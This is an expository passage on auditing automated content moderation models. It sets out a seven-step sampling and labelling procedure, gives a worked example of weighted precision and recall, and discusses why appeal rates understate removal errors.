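EFF has put more emphasis on transparency and appeals. In 2020, it argued that the automated moderation that platforms adopted during the pandemic should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, no longer expect it to be temporary. That makes the other two conditions more important, since users can't wait for human moderators to return.

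Both positions support publishing more than an average error rate. A user whose post is removed needs an explanation and a way to challenge the decision, while an auditor needs to know how often such decisions are wrong and for whom. A platform could meet one of these needs without the other.

### A procedure for buyers and auditors

A buyer or auditor can test a model on the platform where it will work, using the following steps:

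1. Write down the policy, the model's job and the acceptable error rates before seeing any results. A model that removes posts by itself needs a lower false-alarm rate than one that only suggests posts for review.
2. Draw a sample of recent posts from the platform. Run the model on all recent posts, then choose posts at random from those it flags and, separately, from those it doesn't. Include enough posts in each important language and about each protected group, and record how likely each post was to be chosen. When comparing several models, add extra posts on which they disagree.
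3. Ask at least five people to label each post under the platform's own policy. Show them the surrounding conversation but not the model's answer. Include people from the groups that the policy protects, and keep every vote. An expert on the policy can then rule on contested posts and record the reasons.
4. Report results separately for agreed and contested posts. For agreed posts, give precision and recall. For contested posts, also give the share that the model flags, because the majority label may not be the right answer.
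5. Weight the results by how common each kind of post is on the platform. Precision can be much lower there than in a test set with many hateful posts.
6. Repeat the test with at least one other reasonable prompt or answer format. This gives a first idea of the instrument uncertainty, the variation that comes from the choice of model and task design.
7. Run the model on live posts without letting it remove anything, and compare its decisions with those of the current system. After launch, keep labelling new random samples and follow what happens to appeals.

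The fifth step can greatly change the result. Suppose a platform has a million recent posts, and the model flags 20,000 of them. The auditor labels 500 flagged posts and 2,000 unflagged ones.

| | Posts on the platform | Posts labelled | Labelled posts that break the rules | Estimated violations on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 500 | 300 | 12,000 |
| Not flagged | 980,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 2,940 |

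Precision is 300 ÷ 500, or 60%. Each flagged post in the sample represents 40 posts on the platform, and each unflagged post represents 490, so the weighted estimate of recall is 12,000 ÷ 14,940, or 80%. Without weighting, recall would seem to be 300 ÷ 306, or 98%.

Even that estimate is uncertain because it depends on only six missed violations. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true recall could be anywhere from about 65% to 92%. Labelling more of the flagged posts would barely narrow this range, so the auditor should spend any extra time labelling unflagged ones, perhaps starting with those that received user reports.

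The annotators' votes show where the model's errors are. Suppose all five annotators agree about 350 of the 500 flagged posts, of which 240 break the rules, and disagree about the other 150, of which 60 break the rules by majority vote. Precision is then 69% where they agree and 40% where they disagree. The 110 false alarms in the first group are stronger evidence against the model, because all five thought those posts should stay up.

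The platform can't use these results to identify which new posts are contested, because nobody has voted on them yet. It needs another signal, such as the model's confidence or disagreement between prompts, to decide which posts to send to human reviewers. The auditor can use the labelled sample to check how well that signal identifies contested posts and how many posts reviewers would have to read.

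### Following appeals

Appeals can reveal errors that no test included, but they are a poor measure of how many errors there are. Suppose the same platform removes all 20,000 flagged posts, 1,000 users appeal and 400 win. Appeals have then reversed only 2% of the removals, although the audit suggests that 40%, or 8,000, were wrong. Most people whose posts were wrongly removed either never appealed or lost their appeal.

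Appeal and reversal rates rarely capture missed abuse, since nobody appeals a decision to leave their own post up. The platform should also track user reports that the model rejects. Comparing appeal and reversal rates across languages can point to problems, but a low appeal rate may only mean that users don't know they can appeal or don't expect to win.

Who decides appeals also matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lose their Facebook or Instagram accounts by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. Meta maintains that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both claims could be true if AI handles the first stage and many users never get past it. An auditor can check what share of appeals a person decides, and can have people who haven't seen the earlier decisions review a random sample of rejected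 appeals. If the model that removed a post also judges the appeal, it will probably repeat many of its mistakes, and the platform will record them as correct decisions.
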